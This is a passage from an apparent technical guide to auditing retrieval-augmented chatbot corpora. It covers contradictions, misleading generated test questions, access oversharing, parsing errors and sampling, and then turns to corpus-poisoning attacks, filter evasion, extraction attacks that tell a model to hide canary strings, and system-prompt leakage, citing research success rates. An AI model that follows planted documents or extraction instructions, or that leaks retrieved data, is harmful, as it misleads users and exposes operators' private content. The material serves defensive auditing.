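CLAIRE did better as an aid to reviewers. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes checking one article with it and 30 minutes checking another without it. Without CLAIRE, they could use any other tools, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies.

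The same team estimated how common contradictions are in English Wikipedia. They drew 700 facts at random, CLAIRE flagged 44, and human checks confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate is probably higher, because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts. Nearly half of its flags were false alarms. Typical errors by CLAIRE and similar systems include confusing people who share a name, treating rounded numbers as conflicts, and comparing statements about different years.

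Contradictions also occur inside a single document, and people are bad at noticing them when the sentences are far apart. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, argue that a tool should identify the conflicting sentences, because a reviewer told only that a contract contradicts itself has to search it again. They got models to find more conflicting sentences by deleting the ones already found and asking again until the model found no more.

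### Coverage and the trouble with test questions

To find missing content, an auditor needs a list of what people ask. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares real user conversations with a mental health knowledge base to find topics that users often raise but the documents barely mention. When the system doesn't answer a question well, the auditor still has to search the corpus by other means before concluding that the content is missing. *Re:CAP* (2026) notes that the usual scores for answers and retrieved passages can't show which documents the retriever failed to find.

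Many teams test their systems with questions that a language model has written from the documents in the corpus. These questions cost almost nothing but inflate scores. Every question has an answer in the corpus, so the test never shows how the system responds when there isn't one. The questions also tend to reuse the documents' vocabulary, which makes the right passage easier to find. And if a document is outdated, like the old refund page, the expected answer is outdated too, so the system is marked correct for repeating it.

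In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested retrieval for a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology, using 1,851 questions generated from its corpus and 322 real ones collected from students. A typical generated question was a full sentence about the formal requirements for semester registration, while a student wrote "Timetable?". Depending on the retriever, the right page was among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the real questions that had a matching page. Always returning the five most requested pages would have done as well on these real questions.

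Only 165 of the 322 student questions had a matching page. The others needed live data or personal details, or were too vague to match to one document. The best retriever therefore found a known correct page for about 28% of all the questions (0.512 × 0.545). The survey covered one faculty, and a system could answer some of the remaining questions with a timetable lookup or a follow-up question. Still, a team that had seen only the 90% figure would have badly overestimated its chatbot.

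The generated questions also led to the wrong choice of retriever. A hybrid search that combined meaning with keywords performed best on them, but adding keywords didn't help on the students' short questions, and the hybrid took eight times as long as the fastest alternative. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) is more favorable to using generated questions to tune a retriever, particularly when they resemble real ones in format and difficulty, but found them unreliable for comparing the models that write the answers.

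Generated questions remain useful for checking that each part of the corpus is searchable. Shin reports that the teams he had worked with often took all of their test questions from documents in the corpus. To test refusals, he suggests removing about 20% of the documents, writing questions from those, and checking that the system declines to answer.

### Who can retrieve what

An assistant that follows existing permissions can still expose documents that nobody meant to share. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of a site with sensitive personnel documents that is open to "Everyone except external users". Few employees would have come across the site while browsing, but Copilot can find it for anyone who asks a related question. Auditors therefore look for public links, access granted to very large groups, and folders that no longer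 follow their site's access rules.

Many systems use document labels to filter search results, so auditors should check a sample of the labels too. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defenses for RAG systems, reports that some access filters remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong.

Correct labels don't guarantee protection either. In January 2026, customers found that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails marked confidential, despite rules that should have prevented it. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a code error let Copilot read labeled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. An audit of the labels and rules would have found nothing wrong, but an auditor could have caught the error by placing a labeled test email in each folder and asking Copilot about it. To help investigators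 examine such cases later, *AGL-1* (2026) recommends logging each query with the user's identity, the documents and versions involved, and the reason the system allowed or denied access.

### Damage between the document and the chunk

Before a document is indexed, software converts it to plain text, which can change its meaning. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which someone had crossed out "ninety (90)" days and written "sixty (60)". The software dropped the strikethrough, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the chatbot attributed the confusion to drafting errors. For documents where formatting carries meaning, text recognition was 82.9% accurate on average, but only about 53% of the answers were right, compared with 100% when the transcripts were perfect.

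Other errors leave no visible trace. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), one program changed the total on a shipping document from $426,370 to $420,370. The program correctly copied the same total written out in words, so a search for contradictions might have caught the mistake, but most documents state their numbers only once.

The usual quality scores hide such errors because they measure how similar two texts are overall, and one wrong digit hardly changes the score of a long page. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead grades errors by their consequences. A critical error, such as a wrong value in a form, can mislead a reader. A major error leaves a visible gap, and a minor one, such as a typo, preserves the meaning. A single critical error lowers the score of an otherwise perfect page by at least 10 points out of 100, however long the page is.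 The best of the 44 configurations tested scored 90.1. An auditor can grade a sample of pages the same way by comparing the stored text with the original, paying most attention to numbers, tables and crossed-out words.

Chunking mostly affects whether the retriever finds a passage. In *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering*, El Bachyr, Song and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of extracting text from financial reports and six ways of splitting it into chunks. They scored each by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct page, so first place counts 1 and second place ½. On questions about running text, the score ranged from 0.588 to 0.646 depending on the extraction program. The best chunking method used a model to detect changes of topic, but it scored less than two points above cutting at the ends of sentences and produced almost four times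 as many chunks. A simple method that keeps sentences whole may therefore be good enough. These scores measure only whether the system found the right page, so a page with a wrong digit still counts as a success.

### How many documents to read

Reading every document is rarely possible, so auditors take random samples. Suppose that a share *p* of the documents has a certain defect. One randomly chosen document is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and in a large corpus *n* such documents are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one defective document, the auditor needs this probability to be at most 0.05:

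*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

At Wikipedia's contradiction rate of 3.3%, an auditor needs to check 90 randomly chosen facts for a 95% chance of finding at least one contradiction. For a defect in 1% of documents, the required sample is 299 documents, and for one in 0.1% it is 2,995. When the defect rate *p* is small, the required sample is about 3 divided by *p*. An auditor who reads 90 random documents and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 3.3%, but not that it is zero.

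Estimating a rate takes more documents than finding one example. With 95% confidence, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 20 of 400 sampled documents are defective, the estimated defect rate is 5%, give or take 2.1 percentage points. Halving that margin requires sampling four times as many documents.

Both formulas assume that the reviewer recognizes every defect. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the sample needed to find one at a defect rate of 3.3% grows from 90 to 181. Contradictions are especially easy to miss because the reviewer has to search the rest of the corpus for text that contradicts each sampled fact, as CLAIRE does.

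Some pages also matter far more than others. In the Warsaw study, the academic calendar was the source for a quarter of the student questions that had a source in the corpus. A random sample could easily miss it, so it makes sense to read the most requested pages in full and sample the rest. Random sampling is also nearly useless for finding a single document that someone has planted.

### Finding defects nobody listed

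All of these checks look for known kinds of problems. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) tested whether an AI agent could find problems that nobody had described to it. They used the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of 26.5 million web pages for training language models, but the method could also work on documents that a chatbot searches.

The agent could count and filter documents freely but could open at most 300 of them. It was instructed to look for systematic defects but wasn't given any specific ones to look for. Three runs, costing between $2.21 and $2.84 each, produced seven distinct findings. The largest was a network of machine-generated spam on free web hosts, which made up 5.32% of the corpus. The pipeline's filters had let it through, and 86.6% of it would have passed stricter filters too. Other findings included Czech text labeled as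 Slovak and spam stuffed with adult keywords.

A native speaker then labeled documents from each finding, mixed with randomly chosen ones, without knowing which were which. The labels supported six of the seven findings, with defect rates between 53% and 100%, compared with 8% for the random documents. They didn't support the seventh, a supposed network of machine-translated pages, where only 7% of documents were defective.

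The agent wrote each finding as a query that anyone can rerun. The seven queries check all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds without a language model, so the operator can repeat them whenever the corpus changes. They are fast because they use information already stored about each page, such as its web address and detected language. A shop could keep a query that lists every page mentioning a 30-day return period for opened electronics, although that query would have to search the text.

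Giving the model a preselected sample of documents was a more efficient way to discover defects than using the agent. Šuppa and colleagues gave the same model, without tools, 300 documents selected by a fixed rule. The best rule, which picked pages whose language the software was unsure about, led to four confirmed queries for $1.03, while each agent run led to two or three. A random sample was enough to find the largest spam network, since 300 documents would contain about 16 of its pages. The mislabeled Czech text made up only 0.12% of the corpus, so a random sample would need about 2,500 documents for a 95% chance of including any. A sample of pages on which language detectors disagreed contained a higher proportion of it.

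The agent's advantage was that it measured how common each defect was across the whole corpus and explained why the filters had missed it. The study covered one language and had one human judge, and nobody knows how many defects the agent missed. Spam networks also leave patterns in web addresses and other stored information. A refund page that gives the wrong number of days may leave no such pattern, and finding the error still takes someone who knows the right number.

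## Finding documents planted to mislead

In corpus poisoning, someone deliberately adds or changes a document to make the system give the answers they want. Outdated pages and garbled tables, by contrast, get into a corpus by accident. A customer who wants to return used headphones might try to get a false policy into the shop's help pages. A fraudster might try to change the bank account number that a company's assistant gives to its accountants.

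A planted document works only if the retriever picks it for the target question and the model then bases its answer on it rather than on other passages or its training data. If the retriever picks the document 90% of the time and the model follows it 80% of those times, the attack succeeds 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). Defenders can try to lower either rate.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the attack because it affects so few answers. If users ask 10,000 different questions and a planted document targets one of them, a test with 500 randomly chosen questions has a 5% chance of including that question.

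### From five texts to one

The best-known demonstration is *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which Zou, Geng and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They took target questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, and added five texts per question to a corpus of 2,681,468. The system then gave the answer they wanted for 97% of the targets. Two of the defenses they tried, rewording the user's question and screening for unnatural text, were not enough to stop the attack.

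*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that most early attacks assumed the planted texts could outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. Later attacks need only one text. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single document can be enough even for questions that require combining several facts.

Newer models resist somewhat better. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five single-document attacks on eight models, with 100 questions from each of three sets. It used only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. With the PoisonedRAG method reduced to one text, GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer to 30% to 46% of questions, depending on the set. With the most effective of the five attacks, the range was 69% to 91% for GPT-5.5, 91% to 99% for GPT-5.2 and 48% to 60% for DeepSeek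 V4 Flash.

Each of the five attacks succeeded less often, on average, against the four more advanced models than against the four cheaper ones, with drops of 12 to 30 percentage points. The success rate of an attack that presented the false answer as a recent update fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%. A model can't tell from its training whether a fact has changed since then. Success rates also differed between models in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), where 15 attack scenarios succeeded 46.7% of the time against GPT-5.3 and 93.3% of the time against Llama 4.

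Some of these success rates are probably too high. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted every reply that contained the planted answer, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same replies in two ways. In one test with a single planted passage, 60 of 100 replies contained the planted answer, but an AI judge found that only 35 endorsed it.

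It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. OWASP (2026), a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, covers the problem in two entries of its Top 10 for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, "data and model poisoning" fifth, and "vector and embedding weaknesses" ninth. Both poisoning entries are one place lower than in 2025. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the list draws on both a vote and incident data, which sometimes differed.

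The entry names can mislead a company that uses the list as a checklist. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* summarizes the fifth entry as manipulated training, fine-tuning or embedding data. The ninth, which doesn't have "poisoning" in its name, covers RAG systems that take in poisoned documents or leak data between customers. A false help page therefore belongs mainly under the ninth.

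### Why random inspection fails

A random sample of 299 documents is usually enough to find a defect that affects 1% of a corpus, but it would have only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of including any of PoisonedRAG's five planted texts.

Suppose that the auditor reads a randomly chosen share *s* of the corpus. Each planted text escapes with probability 1 − *s*, and all five escape with a probability of about (1 − *s*)⁵. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, this can be at most 0.05:

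*s* ≥ 1 − ⁵√0.05 ≈ 0.45

The auditor would have to read 45% of the corpus, or about 1.2 million texts. At one minute per text and 1,700 working hours a year, that would take one person almost 12 years. If the attacker planted only one text, the auditor would have to read 95% of the corpus.

A reviewer who recognizes only half of the planted texts they read needs to read 90% of the corpus to be reasonably sure of finding at least one of five. If only one text was planted, reading the whole corpus gives a 50% chance of finding it.

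### How a document gets in

Auditors can look for ways that someone could plant a document instead of searching for one already planted. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits examined Ask Astro, an open-source chatbot that answers technical questions about the workflow software Astronomer. *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* describes four findings, two of which concern poisoning.

Ask Astro regularly imported official documentation, discussions on GitHub and Stack Overflow, and user-submitted code. It skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower, but otherwise treated user-written material as being as authoritative as the official documentation.

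The most severe finding was that Ask Astro kept its copy of a discussion after the original had disappeared. An attacker could post false information just before an import and delete it soon afterward. The forum's moderators would probably never notice, but the chatbot would go on using the text. An auditor can look for such copies by listing documents whose originals no longer exist.

Trail of Bits rated the other poisoning problem low in severity. Bugs in the import software let a commenter hide earlier comments or forge a whole discussion under an official name. The common precaution of trusting only posts by the vendor's staff would have failed because the commenter could also forge the author's name. The developers have since fixed the bugs.

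The remaining findings had less to do with false answers. A medium-severity bug in a database library could expose internal documents if a company stored them alongside public ones, and a low-severity weakness could increase computing costs.

Trail of Bits found both poisoning problems by examining how the software imports and processes text. Reading the documents would have revealed either problem only if someone had already exploited it. Trail of Bits recommends that the database automatically reflect deletions and changes at the source, that people keep reviewing the database, and that developers test each import step with simulated attacks. It also warns against relying on forum moderators, who may not share the chatbot operator's goals.

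An audit like this looks for ways an attacker could plant documents, not for actual attacks, so it produces no detection rate. It also can't protect against people who are allowed to edit the documents.

### Signed documents

A digital signature can prove who approved a document and that nobody has changed it since. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) proposes a system for US government agencies that checks signatures before documents enter the corpus. Each document comes with a hash, its source, the date and a signature. The system rejects forged documents and, when it fully enforces signing, unsigned ones.

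RAGShield also gives each source a trust value *τ*, from 1.0 for laws and regulations to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unknown sources. The retriever then ranks passages by

similarity × *τ*^α

where α sets how much trust counts. With α = 1, a public comment with a similarity of 0.9 scores only 0.27, and a regulation with a similarity of 0.5 ranks above it. A third set of checks compares new documents with those already in the corpus and flags any that diverge from official texts on the same topic or that no other document supports.

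Patil tested this on 500 passages with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The complete system reduced the success rate of all five types of attack to 0% (95% confidence interval 0% to 1.9%) and raised no false alarms. Signatures alone stopped all attacks by outsiders, but attacks by insiders with valid signatures still succeeded 8% to 11% of the time, exactly as often as with no defense.

The attacks in this test succeeded at most 13% of the time even without any defense, so the perfect score is less impressive than it seems. The test also used simulated signatures, and Patil notes that most government documents have no signing infrastructure yet. The comparison with existing documents works only if most of those documents are sound. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of the original corpus was already poisoned, and 12.9% of the time when 10% was.

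Patil then looked for an attack that would defeat the system and found one in which an insider replaced 20 existing documents with copies that each had one number changed, such as 1789 instead of 1788. RAGShield compared only new documents with the corpus, so it detected none of the changes, and 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. At the shop, an employee could do the same by changing "14 days" to "30 days" on the genuine refund page.

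A list of hashes like the one Shin recommends would reveal all 20 replacements. The auditor would then need a record of who approved each change. In a corpus with hundreds of legitimate edits a week, someone would still have to check whether the new number is right.

Patil also argues that signing part of a corpus reduces the risk in proportion, so that with 90% of documents signed, outsiders would succeed at most a tenth as often. This seems too optimistic if the system still accepts unsigned documents. PoisonedRAG needed only five texts among 2.7 million, and an attacker could place five texts in the unsigned tenth just as easily. Corpora that include forum posts or public web pages will always contain some unsigned documents.

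### Filters for suspicious text

Most published defenses try to detect a planted document from its text. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, sorts defenses by when they act: during retrieval, during reranking, while the model writes its answer, or afterward, when someone traces a bad answer to its source. Many filters act between retrieval and the answer, when only a few passages need to be checked.

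Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, compared ten defenses on the same retrieved passages. They first used PoisonedRAG's texts, each of which repeats the target question word for word, then deleted the question from each text and changed nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of the texts. The table shows five of the defenses.

| Defense | What it looks for | Planted texts missed, question repeated | Planted texts missed, question deleted | Good passages removed, question deleted |
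|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Text that a language model finds hard to predict | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| RAGuard | Uneven text, or unusual similarity to the question | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Passages that are suspiciously alike | 0% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | Clusters of similar passages with shared terms | 4.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| Contradiction check | Passages that contradict the others | 93.5% | 86.6% | 38.8% |

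RAGuard relied heavily on planted texts repeating the question, which an attacker could avoid. At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym reviewed used planted texts containing the question, so their results may also overstate how well the defenses work. Twelve of the 21 didn't report how many good passages the defense removes at the setting it would use in practice.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender did better because they look for groups of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG plants five similar texts per question. TrustRAG's results still varied widely between subjects. On financial documents, it removed 66.5% of the good passages. On medical documents, it missed none of the planted texts at first, but it missed 83% after Kumar and Sahaym changed only the length of those texts.

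These filters also have less evidence to use when an attacker plants a single text. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, one planted document still succeeded against GPT-5.2 32% to 87% of the time with TrustRAG in use, though some of those replies may have rejected the planted answer. Dahal and Xiong found the opposite weakness in a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage but none of those with five, because planted passages no longer stand out when they make up most of what is retrieved.

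Other defenses target texts whose wording an attacker has tuned to a particular retriever. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) reduced the success rate of one such attack from 90% to 2% or less. Tuned text often reads unnaturally, as Tran and colleagues note, so a person might notice it too. PoisonedRAG's texts are fluent, so the perplexity filter missed them all.

Attackers who know which filter they face can evade it much more often. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites attacks that raised a detector's miss rate to about 96%. Kumar and Sahaym got 97.7% of planted texts past a detector they had built.

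The same survey cites a guardrail that caught every attack in its test, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. If it performed equally well on PoisonedRAG's whole corpus, it would flag the five planted texts and about 40,000 legitimate ones. Reviewers would have to check about 8,000 flags for each planted text. A filter that checks only the ten passages retrieved for each question avoids this work, but at the same false alarm rate it would wrongly remove a passage for about one question in seven.

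### Comparing passages with each other

The contradiction check in Kumar and Sahaym's comparison performed worst overall, missing 86.6% of the planted passages and removing 38.8% of the good ones. It keeps the largest group of passages that don't contradict one another, and five planted passages that agree on a false answer can form that group.

RobustRAG has the model answer separately from small groups of passages, then combines the answers by a vote. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' comparison, single-document attacks on six models succeeded 34% to 99% of the time without a defense and 3% to 44% of the time with RobustRAG. Voting helps much less when an attacker controls most of the passages. When Dahal and Xiong tested a method adapted from RobustRAG with five planted texts per question, the model endorsed the planted answer to 71% of 79 questions.

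AstuteRAG prompts the model to compare the passages with what it learned in training. With this defense, GPT-5.2 gave the planted answer only 4% to 12% of the time, while the cheaper GPT-5-mini gave it 31% to 77% of the time. But all the test questions concerned public facts, which GPT-5.2 may well have seen in training. The defense would probably help much less with private facts such as a shop's return policy.

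Defenses can also introduce errors. Dahal and Xiong examined 40 questions for which TrustRAG had changed whether the planted answer appeared in the reply. It had prevented 16 genuine attack successes but caused 6 new ones. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsements of the planted answer from 35% to 61% on one question set and from 42% to 55% on another. A warning had helped GPT-5.1 in Lai and Huang's experiment, but Dahal and Xiong mainly used Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, and worded the warning differently. Operators should therefore test such a warning on the model they use.

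A low attack success rate can also mean that the system refused nearly every question, because studies usually count a refusal as a failed attack. None of the papers reviewed in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports the share of refusals. In one of Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's released software removed every retrieved passage, including the planted ones, for 84 of 100 questions, which left the model no documents to answer from.

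### Asking the attacker's question first

A planted document has to turn up when a user asks the target question, so it should also turn up when an auditor asks it. The auditor can list questions where a false answer would benefit someone, run them through the retriever and read every passage it returns. For the shop, the list would include questions about refunds, warranty claims, discount codes and where to send payments.

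With 500 questions and ten passages per question, the auditor reads at most 5,000 passages, compared with 1.2 million for random inspection of PoisonedRAG's corpus. Reading the passages is important because the model may ignore a planted text one time and follow it another. In each monthly repeat of the test, the auditor needs to read only new or changed passages, which would also reveal an edited number on the genuine refund page.

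*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that automates part of this work. It runs many different queries and flags documents that appear in the results for unusually many of them. In a test on one million web documents, planted texts of this kind received clearly different scores from ordinary ones. The scanner is suited to texts designed to appear across many queries, and would probably miss a false refund policy that appears only for questions about refunds.

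How well a question list works depends on how well the auditor guesses what an attacker wants. Suppose that the list covers 80% of the questions attackers would choose, that the retriever returns the planted text for 90% of those even when the wording differs, and that the reviewer recognizes it 90% of the time. The auditor would then find about 65% of the planted documents. These figures are invented, and the true ones will differ between companies. An operator can estimate the retrieval and recognition rates by having a colleague plant harmless false documents in a test copy of the corpus and counting how many the auditor finds.

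## Canary and honeypot documents

Auditors can also plant text and see where it appears. Long before RAG, dictionary and map makers included invented entries so that a rival who copied the work would copy those entries too. The news site Futurism calls these traps "mountweazels". A similar device in computer security is the honeytoken. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists four early kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and login credentials.

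In a RAG system, a canary is a marked string or document whose later appearance reveals a leak or unauthorized use. A honeypot document is a decoy that no legitimate user needs, so any retrieval of it is suspicious. People use these words for four different tests, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

| Purpose | What the auditor plants | Where the auditor looks | What counts as a finding |
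|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a system leaks its corpus | Random strings in the retrieved chunks | The system's own answers | A string appears in an answer |
| Proving that another company's system uses a corpus | A unique document, or a hidden pattern in the wording | The other system's answers | The content or pattern appears |
| Raising an alarm about an intruder | A decoy document | The search log | The search returns the decoy |
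| Testing updates, deletions and access rules | A test document with a made-up code | Answers to test accounts | An old, deleted or restricted code appears |

### Catching a system that leaks its documents

In an extraction attack, someone sends a chatbot many prompts telling it to repeat its retrieved passages, then reconstructs the corpus from the replies. Comparing answers with the retrieved text doesn't reliably detect the attack, because legitimate answers draw on the same text and an attacker can ask for the text in disguised form.

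*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense called CanaryRAG. It is based on stack canaries, values that a program keeps in memory next to important data and never changes in normal operation. If the value changes, something has overwritten that part of the memory.

CanaryRAG inserts random strings into the retrieved passages before they reach the model, by default at the beginnings of sentences. The strings mean nothing, so a model answering an ordinary question almost never repeats them. The retriever and the documents in the corpus stay unchanged.

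The software then runs two tasks at the same time. In the target path, the model answers the user's question, and its answer must never contain a canary. The software checks the answer in short pieces as the model writes it. It releases each piece only after checking it together with the next one, since a canary might span both. If a canary appears, the software stops the answer.

An attacker who knows about the canaries can tell the model to leave out strange strings or to write the text backward. To catch this, the oracle path gives a small second model one of the retrieved chunks and the user's question, wrapped in an instruction to reproduce the text. The output must contain the canaries, or in most settings all but one of them. The second model copies them if the question is harmless, but if the question includes an order to drop or disguise them, it tends to obey and the canaries are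 missing from its output.

A canary in the target path suggests that the model is copying retrieved passages to the user, and missing canaries in the oracle path suggest that the question included an instruction to hide them. CanaryRAG treats either result as an attack.

Xie and colleagues tested the CanaryRAG defense on three systems with 500 chunks each and models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They ran two published attacks with up to 1,500 attempts each. Without a defense, the attacks recovered between 49.6% and 97.4% of the chunks, depending on the system and the attack. With CanaryRAG, they recovered between 0.2% and 8.8%. On average, this was 4% of the undefended amount, compared with 60% for the best of the other defenses tested. These figures are for attacks that continue after the first alarm, so a system that blocked the attacker at that point would leak less.

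The defended system raised false alarms on 0.08% to 0.15% of harmless questions. It responded about as quickly as the undefended system because its two paths run in parallel, but it needed 1.9 times as much computation.

The oracle path made little difference against ordinary attacks and a large one against attackers who knew about the canaries:

| Attack | Detected without oracle path | Detected with oracle path |
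|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extraction | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Model told to leave out the canaries | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Model told to disguise its output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The researchers ran this comparison on only one of the three systems, a medical chatbot. CanaryRAG also aims to prevent only large-scale copying of a corpus. If the shop's chatbot told a customer one confidential supplier price in its own words, no canary would appear. An assistant that has to quote contracts word for word might set off false alarms. Xie and colleagues reply that legitimate word-for-word quotation mostly concerns public texts, which need no protection. That may hold for statutes, but a law firm's assistant also has to quote clients' private contracts.

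### A canary that stays silent

Earlier canary checks did much worse. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested two open-source security tools, Vigil and Rebuff, which put a random word in front of the system prompt and raise an alarm if the word shows up in an answer. The researchers built a document chatbot on GPT-3.5-turbo and collected 11,000 prompts that made it reveal its instructions. With default settings, Vigil's canary check caught none of the leaks, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% of any type of leak.

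The chatbot had repeated its instructions but left out the canary, a random word. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model didn't treat the word as part of its instructions. Vigil also encloses the word in the punctuation of a code comment, and models tend to skip comments. Moving the word to the middle of the instructions didn't help.

Adding a line to Rebuff's system prompt did help. The line told the model that the word was a secret, to be included only when someone asked for the instructions. The check then caught 41% of the simplest attacks and up to 94% of the more elaborate ones.

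It isn't clear why CanaryRAG's strings worked so much better even without the oracle path. They sit throughout retrieved passages instead of in front of a system prompt, and the models and attacks also differed. Placement alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because CanaryRAG still detected 97.4% of ordinary attacks when Xie and colleagues put the strings only between chunks.

An operator therefore can't conclude much from a silent canary until they have attacked the system themselves and counted how many leaks the check catches. A check that catches 41% of leaks would miss three separate leaks in a row about 21% of the time (0.59³). Vigil's default check would have missed all three every time in this test.

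### Measuring a leak with a coin flip

An auditor may want to know how much a system leaks, not only whether it is leaking. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measures the amount of leakage for private examples that an operator puts in the prompt to show the model how to do a task, such as sorting patient messages by urgency.

The researchers replaced one of the examples with a canary in a random half of the runs. In every run, they asked the system a question designed to make its answer depend on the canary, then guessed from the answer whether the canary was there. Guessing without seeing the answers would be right about 50% of the time, so an accuracy of 50% means that the answers reveal nothing about the canary's presence, while 100% means that they reveal it every time.

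Choi and colleagues compared three types of canary: random strings of hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and letters A to F), sequences of rare words, and false facts such as "The sun rises from the west." Random strings worked most consistently. One effective way to detect a string was to ask the model to give one answer if the string was in its prompt and another if it was not.

This test found complete leakage both in systems whose prompts forbade the model to reveal the examples and in systems where GPT-5 checked each answer and blocked any that revealed private information. The same GPT-5 check had stopped a cruder attack that asked the model to print its private data. It missed the new attack because the model leaked the information through its choice of one harmless-looking label over another.

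Some systems offer a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. They add random noise so that one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. The coin-flip test gives a lower limit for the true ε:

ε ≥ max{ ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) }

TPR is the share of runs with the canary in which the auditor says it is present, and FPR is the share of runs without it in which the auditor says the same. If these are 50% and 10%, ε is at least ln 5, or about 1.6. If the operator had promised an ε of 1, the system would be faulty, provided the auditor had run enough trials to rule out chance. In the experiments, measured leakage rose with the promised ε, as it should. The noise also made the systems less useful than those with only prompt rules or an output check.

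"Complete leakage" is less serious than it sounds because the auditor knew the canary in advance and only had to confirm that it was there. A stranger would have to extract text they had never seen. Still, confirmation alone can be harmful if the text is a named patient's record. Choi and colleagues didn't test a searched corpus. The same coin flip would work there, but the retriever would also have to find the canary.

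### Proving that another system uses a corpus

The owner of a document collection may suspect that another company's AI system is using it without permission. The owner can usually send that system questions but can't look inside it.

In the best-known real case, the discussion site Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping companies in federal court in Manhattan in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025). Reddit had created a test post that only Google's search engine could read. Perplexity's answers contained the post within hours, according to PPC Land's *Reddit sues data scrapers and Perplexity over unauthorized content access*. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) compares this evidence to marked bills in a bank robbery. Built In's *Reddit Isn’t Just Suing Perplexity* reports that Perplexity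 had denied scraping Reddit's data.

If Reddit's account is right, the test is strong and needs no statistics, because the post could have reached Perplexity only through Google's results. But the test doesn't show which of the companies did the scraping, and it works only with text that has never appeared anywhere else.

An auditor can use *S-RAG* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) to test for texts that are already in circulation, without planting anything. The auditor gives the suspected system the first half of a text, asks it to complete the paragraph, and records how much probability it assigns to the true next words, concentrating on words that are hard to guess. If the text is in the corpus, the retriever will probably find it, and those words become easy to predict. To learn what the difference looks like, the auditor builds a "shadow" RAG system with known contents and trains a classifier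 on its outputs.

S-RAG was 94.1% accurate at detecting whether a text was in the corpus for a set of medical conversations and 86.2% accurate for Reddit posts about travel. When the system reworded queries before searching, accuracy on the travel posts fell to 73.2%. The method also requires the model's probability for each word, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

Half of the texts in these tests were in the corpus, which made false accusations look rarer than they might be in practice. Suppose only one in ten of the texts an owner checks is in the corpus, and the method is right 94.1% of the time both for texts that are in it and for texts that aren't. Then 36% of its positive findings would be wrong.

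An owner who can prepare the documents before releasing them has better options. Watermarking gives a text a hidden statistical pattern that the owner can test for later. *Ward* (2024) used this to test whether a RAG system contains a given collection, with perfect accuracy on a benchmark of fictional articles. *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds watermarked canary documents to the collection and then asks the RAG system about them. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) combines a pattern in word choice with distinctive pieces of knowledge written into each document.

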